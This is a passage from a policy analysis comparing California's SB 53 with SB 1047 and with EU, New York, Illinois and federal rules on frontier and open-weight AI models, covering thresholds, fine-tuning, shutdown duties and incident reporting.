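This rule was much weaker than the one in SB 1047, and unlike that one, its wording clearly excluded from the start any copies that other people had downloaded. A company that published its weights would still have had to disclose whether it could stop the copies on its own servers, but it could easily have stopped those.

Lawmakers dropped the disclosure rule. The enacted text requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and does not mention shutdown. Along with this change, lawmakers made a larger set of cuts by 5 September to answer the bill's opponents. They removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, although the working group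 had advised against revenue thresholds. The Senate approved the result by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What the law requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but drops the $100 million cost test that had dismayed Mowshowitz. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

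A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it reviews them before a release, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law does not prescribe the answers. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

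Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report by the time it releases the model, covering basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. A model card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct, including its release of a model, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escapes the control of its developer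 or user.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

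Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The fines apply to large developers that miss a required publication or report, mislead the public or break their own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the law sets no fine for failing to meet them. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called these provisions "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

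| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to stop training and all copies it controlled | No duty, and no duty to disclose the ability |
| Modified copies | Testing, safeguards and the release ban all took account of copies modified by others | No rules on copies modified by others; new report when the developer releases a substantially modified version |
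| Care owed before release | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk; no release if such a risk remained | Large developers must follow their own published framework and summarise their risk assessments |
| Liability for harm | Fines of up to 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent; damages; court orders | None for the harm itself; up to $1 million for each breach of the reporting rules or the company's framework |
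| Duties on people who fine-tune | Full duties above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | None, unless they probably use over 10^26 operations themselves |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for copies the developer controlled | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; not expressly limited to copies the developer controls |

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A model's computing total includes the original training and any later modification by the developer, but a person is a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Someone who spends $200,000 fine-tuning a published model therefore has no duties under the law. The July amendments were less clear because they counted the original training run towards the total without specifying who had to have done it. A bank with enough revenue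 might have become a regulated developer by lightly fine-tuning somebody else's very large model.

The enacted wording protects the bank but leaves a gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25, the resulting model has passed the threshold of 10^26. Neither company has used that many operations itself, so probably nobody has to report on the model. The February 2024 text of SB 1047 had a similar gap, which lawmakers closed that June with the rule on fine-tuning.

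### Publishing the weights under SB 53

If the model used earlier to compare the versions of SB 1047, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, came from a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, that company would become a large frontier developer under SB 53 when it started training. It would need a published framework from then on. Before release, it would have to report to the state on the risks of using the model internally. It could give the weights to outside testers without triggering the duties that come with a release.

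Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The company must therefore put its report online, with summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it publishes the weights. It doesn't need the state's permission and doesn't have to wait. SB 53 doesn't require it to find out what the model could do after fine-tuning, although its own framework might. But the company may not mislead the public, so if it runs such tests and finds something alarming, it cannot publish a summary that suggests otherwise.

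The framework could restrict the release. If the company has promised not to release any model above a certain level of danger and does so anyway, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in roughly every four and a half hours. The company could also weaken the promise before the release, if it published its reasons within 30 days.

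Under SB 53, the earlier example of a stranger using a fine-tuned copy to do $600 million of damage to the power grid would no longer count as a harm the law addresses. The damage is below the law's $1 billion threshold. The stranger also directed the attack, and the law counts a cyberattack only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Until September the bill had also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack". Dropping those words matters a great deal for open weights, since the best evidence of danger from open models by late 2026 concerned people using them to hack.

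The result would be different if the stranger's copy gave expert-level help with a nerve agent that seriously injured 60 people. That harm would be large enough and of the right kind, so the company would probably have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. The law requires reports of incidents "pertaining to" the developer's own frontier models and does not specify whether a stranger's modified copy counts as one. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm to which a developer's release of a model materially contributed, which suggests that the copy does count.

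On that reading, SB 53 narrows the gap in incident reporting that Mowshowitz had criticised in SB 1047. But the duty to report begins only when the company discovers an incident, and the law doesn't require it to look for one. A company that runs its own model might notice the stranger's questions, while one that has published the weights would probably learn about the attack from the police or the news.

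After that, SB 53 would have little further effect on the company. The state could not fine it for the injuries, only for breaking its framework, missing a report or misleading the public. The victims could still sue for negligence, because the law leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. They would also have better evidence than victims in 2024, since the framework and the risk summaries would be public. If the summaries suggested that the company had tested the model only with its refusals in place, the victims' lawyers could compare this with what OpenAI did in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues expected developers with suspect safety practices to be the most exposed to lawsuits.

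Ball feared that a developer's written admissions would be used against it. That concern applies less to SB 53, which does not require a company to describe how its precautions might fail, but a future opponent could still quote any weakness a company openly reports.

### How earlier critics and supporters responded

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. This is a good reason to expect compliance, but it also suggests that the law would change little at those companies, apart from making it harder for them to abandon these practices. As in 2024, Anthropic's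 view is weak evidence of how people who publish weights saw the bill.

Redwood Research, which had backed SB 1047, registered its support for SB 53, as did the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, and the University of California, some of whose researchers had opposed the earlier bill. The university had its own reason to approve, since SB 53 revived CalCompute and asked planners to place it there if possible. Some of these organisations may have supported SB 53 because they thought a transparency law was better than nothing, not because they preferred it to the stronger bill.

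Business groups continued the dispute over modified copies. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They wanted it to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified, "otherwise accountability will be muddled and innovation chilled", and they asked for clearer treatment of open-source models. Lawmakers did not add the statement about modified models. The groups had a point, because it is unclear whether a publisher must report a stranger's attack. But the consequences are much smaller than under SB 1047. At worst, a publisher might have to send the state a report about a copy it did not control and pay a fine if it failed to.

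The same groups complained that a law based on revenue would miss small companies with dangerous models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on fewer companies. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". This strengthens the suspicion that model size was never Newsom's main objection. A kinder explanation is that a narrow threshold does less harm in a reporting law than in one that imposes "stringent standards". Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

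Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance do not appear in the committee's September lists of supporters and opponents. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, so the absence of these four is weak evidence that the new bill satisfied them.

### The first year of the law

Outsiders cannot easily judge how open-weight developers have complied in 2026. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until the beginning of 2027. The public might not know if an open-weight developer had reported misuse of a downloaded copy.

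The release reports are easier to check because companies must publish them. Meta's report on its Code World Model and Reflection AI's on Beam, both from 2026, contain much of what SB 53 requires of a large developer, including risk assessments and their results. They show that companies publishing weights can produce such documents, but not that the law is why they did. Companies were already publishing similar reports before the law took effect, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The law requires no report for models below its computing threshold, including strong open ones such as Kimi K2.5.

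### Whether SB 53 resolved the disagreement

SB 53 arguably resolved the split over open weights by dropping the provisions that caused it. Li and Lofgren had attacked SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which SB 53 omits. Ball and the AI Alliance had objected to making developers responsible for what others did with their models, and SB 53 does not do this beyond a possible duty to report. A company can publish its strongest model without asking a court or regulator whether the release is reasonable.

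But the dispute over SB 1047 was also about what should happen when a model is too dangerous to publish, and SB 53 does not answer that. The academics who signed the 2024 letter had wanted companies to be accountable for decisions about publishing such models. Under SB 53 the company decides and, apart from the reporting rules, is accountable much as it was before the law, through negligence suits after the harm. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. SB 1047 would have made such care an enforceable duty.

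The second reading is more convincing. Dropping a rule can end an argument about its wording, but the 2024 critics who feared catastrophe could welcome SB 53 without accepting that a dangerous release was harmless, and SB 1047's supporters could do so without accepting that it was safe to leave the choice to companies. From 2027 the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and developers, after hearing from the open-source community among others. It has no instruction to consider whether publishing weights should carry extra duties, so those would need a new bill.

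SB 53 could still change the argument by producing evidence. If a developer's own assessment put an open-weight model above its threshold for catastrophic risk, everyone could read the summary, and legislators would no longer be arguing about a hypothetical release. But this evidence is much less useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer may publish its report on the same day as the model. If the results alarm outsiders, a company can still withdraw a hosted model but not one whose weights are public. SB 1047 had the same weakness, but it also banned releases that were too dangerous. SB 53 has no such ban. It could have required open-weight developers to publish their results a month before the weights, so that outsiders could object while the company could still change its mind.

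## How Europe, New York and Illinois treat open and modified models

Like SB 53, the laws of the European Union, New York and Illinois do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and causes harm with it. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires the publisher of a very large open model to assess the model's dangers, and regulators have said when a modifier takes on the same duties. New York and Illinois mostly copied SB 53. Several federal proposals went further, but none had become law by December 2026.

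### Europe's exemption for open models

The AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Uploading weights to a public site for download counts as supplying the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and will follow its own interpretation.

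As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The provider, normally the company that developed the model, must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act lifts all three duties for open-source models but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because published weights reveal little about copyright compliance or the training data.

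The exemption applies only if anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the weights are public. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. A licence may include reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses. In 2024 Mozilla and its partners complained that SB 1047's definition of open source excluded developers who publish with legal or technical limits, and the European definition excludes many of them too.

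The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Open models are exempt because they help research and their publishers already disclose much of what the paperwork would contain, but publishing a model's weights does not make it less useful to an attacker. The provider of a systemic-risk model must therefore evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers, whatever its licence, though protecting it against hackers does little if anyone can download the weights.

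Europe's threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's. An open model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 exceeds it, but SB 1047 would not have covered that model. Kimi K2.5 falls below the European threshold, but the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. A provider can contest the designation by showing that its model is less capable than those, but not by pointing to its safeguards. This rule is sensible for open weights because other people can remove the safeguards.

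### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

The model used earlier to compare versions of SB 1047 was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third of which is about 6.7 × 10^25. At Clark's rough 2024 price, that much fine-tuning would cost about $47 million, compared with $21 million to reach SB 1047's final threshold. None of the three fine-tunes in the earlier example, costing $200,000, $12 million and $25 million, would make the fine-tuner a provider in Europe.

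If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold for a systemic-risk model at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is a twentieth of the normal threshold for this model, and that much computing would cost about $2.3 million.

| Rule | Threshold for this model | Cost at Clark's price | Which fine-tuners take on duties |
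|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | $21 million | The one who spends $25 million |
| EU, original computing power known or estimated | 6.7 × 10^25 operations | $47 million | None |
| EU, original computing power unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | $2.3 million | Those who spend $12 million and $25 million |
| SB 53 | Probably over 10^26 operations by the fine-tuner | $70 million | None |

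Users of a model can therefore acquire duties because its publisher kept information secret. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but estimating the computing power used to train it also requires knowing roughly how much data the developer used, which the weights do not reveal. California's short-lived 25 percent rule addressed this by requiring developers to disclose enough for fine-tuners to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. The EU's fallback protects the public better than leaving nobody responsible, but it penalises a company for information that somebody else withheld.

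The Commission chose a proportion because the computing power needed for a given modification usually grows with the size of the model. It also reasoned that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This seems to imply, though the Commission did not say so, that a publisher can foresee smaller changes, such as a $200,000 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals, and should consider them when it assesses the risk. If that reading is right, Europe leaves responsibility for cheap fine-tunes with the publisher, as SB 1047's sponsors intended to do in California.

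Above the threshold, the modifier's duties depend on the original model. If the original had no systemic risk, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original did have systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties, including notifying the Commission. Few modifiers will face these duties soon. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and the guidelines call the rule "primarily forward-looking".

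Under EU rules, if a developer makes a model available outside the EU and clearly excludes the European market, a company that then builds the model into a product sold in Europe becomes the provider, even if it changed nothing. A sentence in the licence could therefore move the safety duties from a company that trained a huge model to a much smaller one that downloaded it. SB 1047 would have prevented this by voiding contract terms that shifted liability.

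The one-third rule determines only who has duties under the AI Act. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". If a third party spent $20,000 fine-tuning an open model and used it to disable a European power grid, the Commission could ask whether the model's publisher had properly assessed the risk of such an attack. The grid's owner would have to seek compensation under other laws.

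### New York drops its release ban

New York came close to adopting the part of SB 1047 that mattered most to publishers. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. As signed, it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law firm noted that later regulation or litigation would determine what "unreasonable risk" means. Brooks had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

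The original definition of critical harm also resembled California's. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes it as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. A developer also had to test whether others could use its model to build another frontier model in a way that increased the danger.

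The governor had agreed with lawmakers to amend the act after signing it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments seem to have removed the release ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* tells companies to prepare to publish a safety framework and to file transparency and incident reports, as in California.

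The amendments also removed a clause on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. The original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model may need far less computing power than the one it imitates, so the clause could have covered a small but capable copy that fell below every threshold based on computing power. The clause would have been hard to enforce, because a developer who distilled a rival's model would have had little reason to admit it.

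New York now defines a frontier model almost word for word as SB 53 does, and both definitions count later fine-tuning towards the computing total. Read alone, that wording could make anyone who lightly fine-tunes a huge open model the trainer of a frontier model. California avoids this by counting only a developer's own computing operations. If New York's courts take the same approach, someone who spends $200,000 on fine-tuning will have no duties under the act, and the original model's publisher will have no express duty to account for the modified copy.

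### Illinois adds audits

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as close to those in California and New York. The law's main addition is an independent audit, which SB 1047 had required and California's legislature cut from SB 53. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

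According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a company about to publish weights must issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor might notice that the company had tested its model only with the refusals in place. But the audit is annual and not tied to a release, so it could come months after thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

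The rule on reporting incidents fits open weights badly. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that one kind of critical safety incident involves someone accessing, modifying or extracting a model's weights "without authorization". A company that publishes weights has authorised everyone to download them and usually to modify them, so a stranger who removes the model's refusals would not normally trigger a report on this ground. A licence that forbade that use might change this, but the company would probably never learn of the breach.

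Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was introduced in February as SB 3444. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its frontier model unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that published weights after careless testing could escape a negligence suit that it would face today. This is almost the opposite of what the academics who supported SB 1047 wanted.

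All three state laws reach developers elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. People can download published weights from anywhere, so the laws formally cover a Chinese company that publishes a large enough model, though a state could have trouble collecting a penalty from it.

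### Proposals in Congress

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, defined deploying an advanced system to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Nobody could have deployed a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer complied with the rules of a Department of Energy evaluation programme, and violations would have cost $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. This would at least have let the government examine a model before its weights became public.

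The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification when the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that had safely offered a hosted model for a year would therefore have to treat publishing the weights as a separate decision. This is better than assuming a model is equally dangerous however people access it.

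The act's version of reasonable risk would have independent organisations licensed by the government assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Assessors would therefore have to consider the benefits of an open release, whereas SB 1047 left unclear how far a court would do so. The act would also count help with making a "cyber weapon" if that help was not publicly available, which matters for open weights because SB 53 excludes most hacking that a person directs. But officials could only raise the threshold of 10^26 operations, although open models such as Kimi K2.5 had already become strong with far less computation.

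The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also bring back a shutdown duty by requiring certain companies to be able to stop their systems. It would apply to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that only publishes weights would be exempt, but a cloud company that earned that much from hosting someone else's open model could be covered.

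The bill is less clear about a company that does both. The company would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this duty to copies the company controls, as the wording that ended the same argument in California did. The duty does refer to the technology "of such covered entity", which may be enough to exclude copies held by others. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how companies make weights available, so it could settle the question or bring publishers of weights under the bill.

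AI safety groups welcomed the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard" and that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said it closed a gap in the law. Neither mentioned downloaded copies in the quoted remarks, so their support is little evidence that people who fear catastrophe have agreed on what to do about open weights.

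Two other proposals would let the government stop a release. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Anthropic, which had not endorsed SB 1047, offered lawmakers its own draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

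The word "imminently" could make Anthropic's test hard to apply to open weights, because the danger from a published model may depend on a stranger who fine-tunes it six months later. If officials had to show that an attack was close, they could rarely act before publication, the only time when blocking a release would work. If they could consider what future users might foreseeably do, their power would resemble SB 1047's release ban, except that a federal official would decide instead of the company.

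Other proposals would encourage publication. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed protecting leading companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The think tank conceded that the range of models strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish might be narrow. Its plan would give companies a reason to publish, which liability alone does not, but someone would still have to decide whether a model had passed its evaluation.

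None of these federal proposals had become law by 1 December. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting that bill and might proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The changes they listed concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, not the release of weights.

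Trahan's changes to the rules on state law could still affect open models. The July version would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while her revision would override only weaker state laws. Under the revision, New York could restore its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which could leave the decision on such a ban to the federal government.
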